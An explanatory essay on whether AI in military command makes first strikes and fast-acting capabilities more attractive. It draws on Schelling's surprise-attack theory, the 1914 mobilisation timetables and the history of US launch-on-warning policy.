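# Whether AI in military command pushes toward first-strike and fast-acting capabilities

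## First strikes, fast action and the place of AI in command

Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in military command, meaning gathering warning, choosing targets, planning attacks and advising the people who order them. Most of it is machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Supporters expect faster and better-informed decisions. Critics fear that a force able to see and act sooner will want to act sooner, and that its rivals will expect this and prepare for it. Strategists worked out most of the theory behind this fear in the late 1950s, when they were concerned with radars and bombers, and that theory is still the clearest way to describe what AI might change.

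### Striking first, and the reasons for it

A first strike is an opening attack meant to destroy enough of the enemy's forces or leadership to cripple its reply. The term describes the attack's purpose, while "preemptive" and "preventive" describe why the attacker acts now. A government launches a preemptive strike when it believes the enemy is about to attack, and a preventive strike when it sees no imminent attack but wants to stop a threat it expects later.

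*Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, distinguishes preemptive attacks, made to strike first rather than second, from preventive attacks, made to fight sooner rather than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of preemption. Its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were preventive. Governments blur the distinction when it suits them, and the 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" for both. The study also describes "operational preemption", which means acting before the enemy does in a war that has already begun, for instance by hitting forces before they disperse. Software that finds targets quickly is useful for operational preemption too, and using it that way is poor evidence that anyone wanted to start the war.

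### Fast weapons and fast decisions

A fast-acting capability is a weapon, plan or command system whose value depends on use within minutes or hours. The economist Schelling distinguished this from speed of flight in *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026) excerpts at length. The Polaris missile could reach its target quickly, but it sat in a submarine that an enemy would struggle to find, so a president could wait before firing it. The armies of 1914 moved only as fast as trains, but their generals thought that a few days' delay could be ruinous. Once crews have fuelled a missile that cannot stay fuelled for long, its owner also has to use it soon or accept being less ready than before.

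The important factor is therefore how long a leader can leave an option unused before it loses its value. A government can prevent an enemy from destroying its retaliatory force on the ground by building forces that survive the attack or by adopting launch on warning, which means launching nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Schelling noted that the two compete for the same money. A government whose force can survive an attack has time to check an ambiguous warning, while one whose force must launch within fifteen minutes has to choose between the risk of starting a war over a false alarm and the risk of losing the force.

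### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling made his central argument in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and then in a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a later edition, Schelling (1980), the chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks he is about to shoot, and either may fire in what he honestly regards as self-defence.

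A small model gives the arithmetic. Let F be the cost of striking first, S the cost of being struck first, and p the probability that the rival will strike. Peace costs nothing. A government that strikes pays F for certain. A government that waits pays S with probability p, so its expected cost is p × S. If striking first forestalls the rival's attack, it is the cheaper course once

p > F / S.

With S at 100 and F at 60, a government has reason to strike once it puts the chance of a rival attack above 0.6. Suppose it then acquires a better way of finding the rival's missiles, so that fewer of them survive to hit back. F falls to 30, and the threshold drops to 0.3. A government that put the danger at 0.4 would have waited before but now has a motive to attack, even though the rival has done nothing. Greater vulnerability also lowers the threshold. If F stays at 60 and S rises from 100 to 200,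 the threshold is again 0.3.

If the rival has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, going first spares the attacker very little, and F is nearly as large as S. At F = 95 and S = 100, only near-certainty of attack would justify striking. When this holds for both sides, neither gains by striking first in a crisis, a condition called crisis stability. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) judged the American and Soviet arsenals by the same comparison, weighing the harm from striking first against the potential harm from waiting. They found no undue instability. The types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the totals, so cutting numbers alone could reduce stability.

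Schelling's own criterion is slightly more general. He compared the loss from wrongly attacking, when the rival would have stayed at home, with the loss from wrongly waiting, and stated the threshold as odds. With F = 30 and S = 100, the loss from wrongly attacking is 30 and the extra loss from wrongly waiting is 70. Odds of 30 to 70 are a probability of 0.3, as before. An attacker who meets a rival already on the move will probably face a worse war than one who catches him unprepared. If the loss from that war is 60 instead of 30, the extra loss from wrongly waiting is only 40, and the threshold rises to odds of 30 to 40, or a probability of about 0.43. F/S therefore overstates the temptation to strike first when the rival really is about to attack.

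So far p has been a fixed number. The burglar story is disturbing because p seems to reinforce itself, and Schelling asked whether this could happen between players who calculate. He scored peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0 and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. He then gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident. At 0.2 each, a policy of holding back is worth 0.64 to both players, and attacking a rival who means to hold back is worth only 0.4. Both hold back, and because each can see that the other has made the same calculation, neither has anything further to fear. At 0.8 each, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 0.5, with no gradual build-up. Fears that both sides can see are either enough on their own to cause an attack or make no difference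 to the decision.

Schelling's answer is less alarming than the one people usually attribute to him. Mutual fear does build up in his analysis, but only when something besides calculation is involved. That could be nervousness, where each of two armed men sees the other's hand shake and becomes more likely to fire. It could also be a committee whose vote depends on who happens to attend, or a fallible warning system, which is the factor that bears most directly on AI.

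A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not there. With a fixed equipment budget, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. A government that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it responds. This makes it less likely to be caught by surprise but more likely to attack because of a false alarm, such as a flock of seagulls. Its rival, now in greater danger of a mistaken attack, lowers its own standard of evidence, which in turn increases the danger to the first government.

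In an invented example of this loop, each side's probability of attacking is 0.05 plus a fraction of the probability it assigns to the other attacking. If the fraction is one half, both probabilities settle at 0.10. At four fifths they settle at 0.25, and at nine tenths, 0.50. That last figure is well above the 0.3 threshold in the earlier example, so two governments that were only nervous now have grounds to attack deliberately. Schelling's condition for the loop to settle is that the two sides' reactions, multiplied together, stay below 1.

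The simple model omits several factors that affect the decision to strike. *Striking First* builds on the same two variables, the advantage of striking first and the certainty of the threat, but discusses these other factors at length. A state whose attack looks unprovoked loses support abroad and at home, which is partly why Israel chose not to preempt Egypt in October 1973. Waiting also has a value that F/S does not include, because a rival may still back down, as the Soviet Union did over Cuba. F, S and p are all guesses. A government is also not a single decision-maker, and Schelling himself wrote that a hurried decision may depend on who is in the room and which staff studies are finished. The historical record suggests that these factors matter a great deal, since *Striking First* calls the 1967 war arguably the only unambiguously preemptive one in a century. The model is useful for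 judging whether a new technology raises or lowers the temptation to strike first, but it is a poor guide to how often states do so.

### Where AI enters command

Command and control is the people, procedures and machines through which commanders receive information and give orders. The nuclear part is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and it includes the warning sensors, links, procedures and command posts that support decisions on nuclear use. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* by Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general. Many conventional networks feed into these systems. In conventional war, officers call the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage the kill chain. This section uses the same sequence for both nuclear and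 conventional war.

AI's role in command begins with sensing. Satellites, radars, drones and underwater microphones produce far more data than people can watch, and machine learning can pick out a missile launch, a vehicle or the sound of a submarine. Michael Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks to train on, so developers would have to train a launch detector on simulated ones. An enemy might also hack or spoof the detector.

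The next step is fusing many reports into one picture. Software can match a radar track to a photograph and an intercepted signal in near real time. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, applied computer vision to this kind of work, and the Maven Smart System now does it on a much larger scale. Shanahan worries most about errors at this stage, because a mistaken identification in a conventional intelligence system can pass into a briefing on nuclear options, and its readers may not know that a machine made the identification.

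Planning staffs compare courses of action, and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can help them define a problem and analyse a mission. Shanahan considers today's models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear use. He wants staffs to disclose when they use these models to prepare nuclear options.

The US nuclear command expects to use AI in decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" and stay subordinate to human authority. Having a person decide offers less protection when that person is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and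 Mark Burdick in which participants who did a monitoring task unaided did better than those who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

Executing means getting the order to the forces and carrying it out. Some of this has been automatic for decades. Once a person activates the American Emergency Action Message, the system delivers the launch order to dispersed commanders by itself. AI's main addition is to let uncrewed aircraft and vessels keep operating with less human direction. That raises the question of delegation, which means giving a lower commander or a machine authority to act without a new order from the top.

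The last step is assessment, when someone has to judge whether the strike worked and whether to strike again. Software that can find a launcher in an image could in principle compare pictures from before and after an attack. A quick, correct answer would prevent needless second strikes. If the software wrongly reported that launchers had survived, its report would be an argument for attacking again at once.

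Very little of this yet involves the nuclear decision itself. As of September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal nuclear decision procedures. But he thought AI would almost certainly be used indirectly, through the systems around them.

### How AI could hasten a strike, or delay one

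AI could make a disarming attack look feasible. Such an attack, known as counterforce, targets the enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. Mobile missile launchers and submarines survive it best because the attacker doesn't know where they are. If drones and seabed sensors could track them, and software could pass their positions to waiting weapons, F would fall for the side doing the searching and S would rise for the side being searched for. Both thresholds would drop, and the side being searched for may well strike first, even without proof that the tracking works. Shanahan identifies the loss of confidence itself as the danger.

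AI can also add to the pressure by leaving less time to decide. If it speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing so quickly, or dying so early, that they could not make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees this as an incentive to adopt launch on warning and to delegate launch authority in advance. This can happen even if F and S stay the same, because hurried people estimate p by snap judgement and so estimate it less well. Hurry also increases the risk of inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act has an unintended effect on the enemy. The obvious example is a strike on a communications network that happens to carry both conventional and nuclear orders.

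Each side may also fear being slower than the other. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, spoke of operating at "machine speed", where the aim is to act before the opponent has settled on a response. Each side can conclude that the other will soon manage this, and that belief is enough to raise p on both sides even if the software works less well than expected. Shanahan accordingly counts the mere perception that a rival is automating its nuclear command as a possible source of instability.

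Each of these has a counterpart that works the other way. The most intuitive is better warning. A detector that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds should weaken Schelling's loop, since a government would no longer have to accept false alarms to protect itself from surprise. But Schelling cautioned that some improvements change the trade-off between the two errors in a way that tempts each side to make its system more sensitive, which can produce more false alarms in total. He called these perverse innovations. Whether an AI detector would be one depends on how its owners set it.

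AI may also help forces stay hidden. An uncrewed submarine or bomber that could remain on patrol for months would be harder to catch at its base, and a country with few nuclear weapons might feel safer with one. But it would carry nuclear weapons with nobody aboard to make a judgement when something went wrong. Horowitz also doubts that attackers will be as good at finding and destroying hidden forces as the first argument requires. An attacker would have to track every launcher at the same time, pass on the positions and hit the launchers before they moved, while the defender tried to deceive it. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly.

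Finally, software that recognises a launch sooner seems to give a leader more time to think, but how that time is used depends on the government's strategy. A government that relies on its forces surviving an attack can use the time to check the warning, while one that relies on launch on warning may use it to launch its missiles more reliably, which would not reassure a rival that saw this.

Horowitz reconciles the two lists by looking at trust and security. Early in the life of a technology, people tend to expect too much of it, and automation bias is at its worst. Later they may trust it too little and so forgo warning that would have helped. With experience, expectations and performance should converge. Throughout, he argues, the states most confident in their second-strike capability will take the fewest risks with AI, while those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps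 Pakistan, will find automation more tempting. He presents this as a prediction and says the evidence for an empirical judgement does not yet exist.

### What would count as evidence

Plausible arguments are easy to make on either side, so the claim has to be tested against evidence. If AI pushes states toward early action, there should be changes in doctrine, purchases, alert levels or decisions that would not have happened without it. For example, a state might adopt launch on warning and explain that its mobile missiles can no longer be hidden. A military might justify a budget request for a faster missile by saying that the targets software now finds stay valid only briefly. A state might put its bombers on higher alert because a rival had automated part of its command, or a leader might order a strike earlier than planned because a target list was ready. An official's speech about the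 need for speed would not be enough evidence, although it may explain one of these changes.

It is hard to show that a change would not have come without AI. Faster missiles shorten the time for decision whatever software a state uses. If Horowitz is right that insecure states are the most drawn to automation, the same insecurity could lead a government both to buy AI and to put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. Finding the two together would then show very little about whether one caused the other. Dated documents that give reasons would be much better evidence, as would a comparison between equally vulnerable states that use AI differently. Decisions against automation should be counted too. The United States chose not to develop an uncrewed nuclear version of its B-21 bomber, and the general then in charge of the bomber force said he liked having a person in the loop.

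Secrecy limits all of this, but there is also a more basic problem. Schelling saw that if rivals agreed to make their warning systems less quick to trigger an attack, neither could verify that the other had complied. How readily a side will attack on a warning depends less on its radars than on how long its commanders will wait to be sure, which outsiders cannot observe. They also cannot observe how high an AI system's confidence score must be before an officer would believe its report of incoming missiles.

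## The war plans of 1914

In 1914 the speed at which Europe's armies could act depended on railway timetables. The continental powers kept only part of their wartime strength in uniform. The rest were reservists who had done their service and gone home, and calling them up could multiply an army's size in about two weeks. After a mobilisation order they had to report to a depot, collect their equipment and join a unit, which then travelled by rail to the frontier with its horses, guns and food.

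Railways could move armies on a huge scale, but the movements were hard to change because every train occupied track and engines that another train needed. General staffs therefore planned the whole movement in peacetime. In a retelling on the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), the German deployment took a year of planning and 11,000 trains running at ten-minute intervals.

### What a few days were worth

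An army that mobilised first would have more men at the frontier until its opponent caught up. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) collects evidence of how much officials of the time thought this advantage mattered. The French commander, Joffre, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed answering German preparations. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, warned Austria on 30 July that every hour made the situation worse. But the Prussian war minister, Falkenhayn, thought Germany could start mobilising two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner, although at other moments he too wanted to go first.

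A country can get a head start only if it can hide its preparations, at least briefly. The Russians had reason to think Austria could, because in 1912 it had mobilised in Galicia, on their border, without their noticing. Their foreign minister, Sazonov, apparently believed that Russia could do the same, but on the morning of the Russian mobilisation the German ambassador walked into his ministry holding one of the red posters that announced it. Van Evera calculates that rivals spotted most secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. Going first therefore gained a country two to four days at most, which was about as much as the generals thought could matter.

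### Why German mobilisation meant war

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. The plan named after Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, relied on Germany's faster mobilisation to attack France before Russia could bring up its larger army. The route ran through neutral Belgium and the railway junction at Liège, with its bridges and tunnels. Moltke wrote before the war that the advance would hardly be possible unless Germany held the city.

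Moltke thought Germany could take Liège, which was ringed by twelve forts, only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts. But German mobilisation would cause Belgium to mobilise and, as a matter of routine, strengthen Liège, so Germany's chances would worsen the longer it waited after calling up its reservists. The planners therefore assigned units of the standing army to cross the border as soon as the order came, long before the rest of the army was ready. Germany had no plan for mobilising and then holding its troops at the frontier while diplomats talked, as other governments could.

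Surprise also required secrecy within the government. According to Van Evera, the planners hid the Liège operation from the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, from Admiral Tirpitz, and possibly from the Kaiser. Bethmann conducted the crisis diplomacy without knowing that a mobilisation order would start this attack almost at once, so he could not have explained the danger to the British or the Russians.

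### From the Russian order to the German declarations

After the assassination of its archduke at Sarajevo, Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia, which regarded itself as Serbia's protector, began preliminary measures on 25 July and announced a partial mobilisation, against Austria only, for 29 July. Russian generals then told ministers that they had no plan for a partial mobilisation and that improvising one would disrupt any later general mobilisation. The ministers thought they had to choose between mobilising fully and backing down.

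- **29 July:** Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, pressed Bethmann to mobilise against Russia, and accepted that this would probably bring in France. The German foreign secretary, Jagow, warned Russia that mobilising against Austria would compel Germany to mobilise too.
- **30 July, 6 p.m.:** Russia ordered general mobilisation.
- **31 July:** Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11.45 a.m. and ordered preliminary measures at 1 p.m., 19 hours after the Russian order. Germany then sent ultimatums to Russia and France.
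- **1 August:** France decreed mobilisation at about 4 p.m. Germany ordered full mobilisation, declared war on Russia and sent troops into Luxembourg.
- **3 August:** Germany declared war on France, which, as HuffPost recounts, had refused to promise neutrality.
- **4 August:** German troops attacked Liège, and Britain decided to enter the war.

Van Evera concludes that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial Russian mobilisation, before it knew of the general one. This counts against the view that each order forced the next. If Van Evera is right, a more flexible Russian plan might not have prevented the war. The attack on Liège achieved less than the planners had hoped. The first assault on the forts failed, although the Germans took the city on 7 August, early enough for the advance to go ahead.

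### The Kaiser, Moltke and Staab

On the afternoon of 1 August, a report from London suggested that Britain might keep France neutral if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and that the troops would arrive as a disorganised mob without supplies. The Kaiser said bitterly that Moltke's uncle, who had held the same post, would have given a different answer.

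The Kaiser then told King George V in a telegram, which Weapons and Warfare reproduces, that "technical reasons" prevented him from countermanding mobilisation, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, so Moltke's refusal did not decide whether France would enter the war.

General von Staab, who ran the railway division and would have had to redirect the trains, heard about this conversation only after the war. He took it as an insult to his department. In 1925 he published a book of tables and charts to show that the change had been feasible. According to Tsouras (2013), Staab concluded that four armies, totaling a million men, could have been moved east within ten days.

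Staab had a reputation to defend, and a timetable drawn up eleven years later could not be tested. Even if four armies could have been moved east, they would have needed supplies and a campaign plan there, and Germany would have had few troops left facing France, which was mobilising. Still, Staab was the officer best placed to know what the railways could do, and Van Evera notes that many other writers also think German soldiers exaggerated the difficulty. When Moltke said "cannot", he may have meant that the trains could not be rerouted, or that rerouting them was a terrible idea. Nobody sent for Staab, and the Kaiser had no way of telling which Moltke meant.

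### The cult of the offensive

Timetables made a lead of a few days possible. Van Evera argues that Europe's armies thought such a lead would be decisive because they had convinced themselves that attackers would win. By 1914 machine guns, barbed wire and the railways themselves all favoured the defender, and recent wars had shown it, but officers explained the evidence away. The French general Foch, for example, argued that better firearms help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With rifles that fire ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is still two to one, and the calculation ignores that the defenders are in a trench while the attackers are crossing open ground.

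Much of the behaviour of July 1914 follows from this belief. If attacks succeed easily, a small advantage in numbers wins a lot of territory, so each state has reason to mobilise first and in secret. In terms of the earlier model, leaders expect to lose less by striking first and more by being struck first. Planners prepare only for attack, so politicians who want something more limited have no plan for it. Van Evera argues that if the Germans had understood how strong the defence was, they could have mobilised and stayed behind their own frontier.

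Jack Snyder, in the same 1984 issue of the journal, attributed the bias to relations between soldiers and civilians. General staffs tend to prefer offensive plans because these let them set the terms of the war and give the army a larger role, and weak civilian control leaves that preference unchecked. In his account the problem is partly institutional, so better information about machine guns might not have corrected it.

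Scott Sagan, another political scientist, raised good objections in 1986. He argued that alliances required offensive plans whatever generals believed about firepower. France could protect Russia only by being able to attack Germany, and Russia could protect Serbia only by being able to attack Austria. He also thought the German plan had come close enough to success that trying it was not foolish.

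The theory also has to distinguish the pressure to move first from the fear of a stronger Russia later. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent by about 1917, and Jagow later recalled Moltke telling him in May 1914 that Germany should fight while it could still win. That is an argument for a preventive war, and a slower timetable would not have removed it. Van Evera attributes this fear to the cult of the offensive too, since a larger Russian army is less frightening to a country that trusts its defences. But he calls the war preemptive only "in some modest measure", counting early mobilisation as well as early attack, and admits that nobody can establish the motives with finality.

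### Did the plans carry leaders along?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called 1914 a "war by timetable". In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg returned to that phrase and rejected the idea that military schedules had overwhelmed a political process that was otherwise heading for agreement. He found astonishingly little discussion of what a settlement might look like, so there was not much of a process to overwhelm. He also argued that the risk of war would have made governments compromise. A government could therefore raise that risk deliberately, and Germany's late interest in a compromise may have been hard bargaining. He thought the Russians and French were duplicitous about their military moves because they knew how dangerous those moves were.

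This is a strong argument against the idea that Europe went to war by accident, but a weaker one against the claim that secrecy made the crisis harder to manage. Van Evera has evidence that British leaders did not know that German mobilisation meant war, and that Sazonov left his talks with German officials thinking it did not. A minister could know that mobilising was dangerous without knowing that Germany would attack Liège within days. Trachtenberg's essay also gives an example of expert doubt reaching a minister. Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister, took a hard line in meetings but informally made sure that Sazonov knew how weak Russia was, and Russia still mobilised.

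Lieber argues in *The New History of World War I* that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. On his account, they neither lost control of events nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, speed was part of Germany's plan for fighting the war but had little to do with its decision to go to war. A government that has already chosen war will want the fastest timetable it can get, so historians may mistake the timetable for the cause.

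Some evidence fits Lieber's argument poorly. The Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. But a quick victory over France would not have ended the war, and Moltke himself had written that an offensive against Russia would be "an interminable affair". German officers could have expected both a fast opening campaign and a long war. They were not reluctant to fight, either. The historian Mombauer quotes a witness who saw beaming faces and handshakes in the War Ministry when the war began. Snyder replied to Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008), and scholars still disagree about how much Germany wanted.

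*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) gives a reading in which the plans matter more. It argues that Bethmann took a "calculated risk" by backing a local Austrian war against Serbia. He hoped to split Germany's opponents and accepted that the war might become continental. The gamble failed when Russia ordered general mobilisation. A leader taking such a risk needs time to stop when it goes wrong, and the German plan gave Bethmann hardly any once mobilisation began. The evidence seems to show, at most, that the timetables shortened the crisis and helped to spread the war westward. It is much harder to show that they made Germany willing to fight.

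### What carries over to automated command

The clearest parallel with AI is that leaders in a crisis choose among options prepared in peacetime. Van Evera suspects that Russian officers avoided planning a partial mobilisation partly because they feared that ministers would use it. A decision-support system can unintentionally narrow the choice in a similar way, because it won't show options its designers left out. But software might have helped the Kaiser, since computers are good at calculations such as rerouting thousands of trains. A staff that could do this in an hour would have found it harder to say that the change was impossible.

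AI could make expert advice harder to check. The Kaiser could have summoned Staab and asked him, but there may be no officer who can explain why an opaque model rejected an option. Secrecy would add to the problem if politicians did not know what a preparatory order would set in motion, as with Liège. A government cannot warn a rival about an automated sequence if it does not know that its own alert procedures start one.

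There are large differences, however, between 1914 and the present. In 1914 people gave every order, and ministers had days to exchange telegrams, while a leader warned of a missile attack today may have minutes. Mobilisation was also public, with posters on walls and reservists boarding trains, so rivals usually found out in less than a day. A commander's trust in software produces no such public signs. Finally, no government in 1914 faced a rival with a second-strike capability, which could destroy it even after it had successfully attacked that rival.

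Railways did not require Germany to attack in the west, either. The elder Moltke, the uncle the Kaiser had in mind, also had railways and planned for a war on two fronts, but he intended to defend against France and make a limited attack on Russia.

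## Launching nuclear missiles on warning

Countries that keep nuclear missiles in underground silos have to think about minutes, whereas the general staffs of 1914 were afraid of losing a few days. A silo can't move, so an enemy can locate it in peacetime and plan an attack years ahead. Its concrete protects the missile inside only while enemy warheads are inaccurate, and by 1970 American officials worried that the Soviet Union would soon put several accurate warheads on each of its largest intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). If the Soviet Union launched them, a president would have about half an hour to fire the American ICBMs or risk losing them.

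Launch on warning means firing ICBMs after receiving warning of a nuclear attack but before the incoming missiles land. Unlike bombers, ICBMs cannot be recalled, so a president who fired them on a false alarm could not undo the mistake.

Planners also wanted fast missiles because of their targets. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that obtains and publishes secret American records, has collected documents on launch on warning. One from the 1960s lists 600 "time-urgent" targets, such as Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, that the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, had to destroy before the forces there could attack. Some missiles would fail, so planners assigned an average of 1.67 to each target, or about 1,000 in all. Eugene Zuckert, the Air Force secretary, asked for 1,200 because he expected reconnaissance satellites to find more targets. Critics of military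 AI fear that better ways of finding targets will similarly create demand for more fast missiles. In Zuckert's case, however, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, held the number at 1,000.

### How many minutes there are

A missile fired from the Soviet Union would have taken roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites that detect the heat of a launch give 25 to 30 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), while earlier radars gave about 15. A missile from a submarine off the American coast left three to seven minutes' warning. Officers then have to check the alarm, which took six minutes in November 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. A 1975 RAND study allowed about seven minutes after the president's decision for the order to go out and for Minuteman missiles to launch and reach high altitude.

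| Minutes | ICBM seen by satellite | ICBM seen only by radar | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before impact | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| Checking the alarm | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sending the order and launching | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Left for the leader | 12 | 2 | −6 |

The figures come from different years and systems, so the totals are rough. The twelve minutes in the best case also have to cover finding the president, connecting the advisers and briefing everyone. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes a series of conference calls, first to weigh the warning data, then to coordinate a response and finally to oversee the transmission of orders. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, assumed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide.

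Slow procedures could use up most of the twelve minutes. Analysts at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas allowed four minutes for transmitting the order and eleven for the launch crews to act on it, which would reduce the twelve minutes to four. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a persistent critic of the policy, said the crews needed three minutes at most, which brings the total for both steps back to seven. McNamara told a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes was enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. By the table's arithmetic, that would have left the president two minutes.

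The values in the submarine column are below zero even with the longest warning. A 1981 Pentagon study assumed that the first attacks on American command systems would come 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water, and found no combination of equipment and procedure that was fast enough. Soviet submarine missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy silos, but they could hit the people and radios needed to send a launch order. They could also explode above the silos to stop the American missiles from leaving, which planners called a pindown attack.

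### How the United States came to keep the option

McNamara seems to have hated the idea of launching on warning. In 1962, General Bernard Schriever argued that new warning satellites would make it possible. A witness remembered McNamara replying furiously that it would never happen while he and Kennedy were in office, even if the alternative was to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles. That August he turned down the Air Force's plan to deploy the satellites. He thought they were too expensive, and hardened silos had made early warning less important.

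The idea survived inside Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Its planners concluded in 1968 that "fire on warning" was the best military answer to a pindown attack but was politically unacceptable. They expected the objections to weaken as warning systems improved and decision procedures became more streamlined.

A Nixon White House briefing paper called firing on warning "dangerous and irresponsible" because half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, but it added that a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year. Those satellites entered service in the early 1970s. Bruce Blair, a launch officer between 1972 and 1974, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times in that period.

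Each side also suspected the other of having already chosen to launch on warning. In about 1969 the Soviet specialist Georgy Arbatov told an American official that neither country would wait if it received warning of an attack. At arms control talks in 1970 a Soviet general implied that American military manuals assumed as much. Under Carter, American intelligence reported that up to 70 per cent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes.

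American officials disagreed about what to do with the capability. Some wanted to keep Moscow unsure whether the United States would use it, because Soviet planners who could not rule out an immediate launch could not count on destroying the Minutemen. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted this argument but objected that a president who could decide within minutes "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The war plan that took effect on 1 October 1979 nevertheless included a Minuteman option called "launch under attack", which, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it, amounted to launch on warning.

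William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, urged him to have the option withdrawn. Odom wrote that the warning system was not good enough to establish that the ICBMs were under attack, and that many of the missiles were aimed at Soviet silos that would be empty by then. The explosions might also destroy American warheads arriving a few minutes later. Brzezinski probably did not pass the memorandum on. In 1981 Ronald Reagan directed the United States not to "rely on" irrevocable launch on warning, but he also wanted Soviet planners to remain uncertain about the American response.

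The 1981 study found that the command system probably could not carry out a launch on warning. The National Security Archive regards this finding as an important motive for the Reagan administration's efforts to improve command systems. The sequence is unusually good evidence of a push toward speed, because dated documents show an option that the equipment could not support and then a programme to improve the equipment. But officials wanted the option because they thought the silos were vulnerable, so better sensors alone did not produce it. McNamara had also shown that a defence secretary could refuse it.

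George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama both criticised the reliance on rapid launch, but neither changed it as president. Hays notes that the government is still deliberately unclear about whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or only once an attack was over.

### Submarines and the option of waiting

In 1970 Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, listed three responses to vulnerable silos: the United States could acquire a first-strike capability, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and "move entirely to sea". He thought launch on warning would be inexcusably dangerous in an intense crisis. With missiles hidden at sea, as Polaris missiles were, a president can wait to see whether any warheads arrive. RAND's 1975 study came close to the same conclusion. It supported having the technical ability to launch quickly as a deterrent, but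 concluded that saving the ICBMs was not important enough to justify a decision to use it.

The United States built the submarines but also kept the silos. Officials worried about how leaders would behave in a crisis if they thought a large part of the force was vulnerable. War planners also still had targets that had to be hit quickly. Submarines were harder to contact, since a submerged crew depends on very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater, and the transmitters might not survive an attack.

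For that reason submarines are only part of a second-strike capability. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) called for an end to launch on warning and to the first use of nuclear weapons, and for a command system robust enough to order retaliation after an attack. The Soviet Union worried about the same weakness and built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for passing on launch orders if its leaders were dead. A submarine on patrol gives its own government time to wait, but close to an enemy's coast it can also cut the enemy's warning to the 3.5 minutes given in the 1981 study.

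### The false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that handles missile warning, showed a large Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and in the Pentagon's command centre. Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow entered the live warning display. Press reports said somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

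Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Officers then checked the sensors directly. The satellites showed no missiles, and after six minutes the officers dismissed the alarm.

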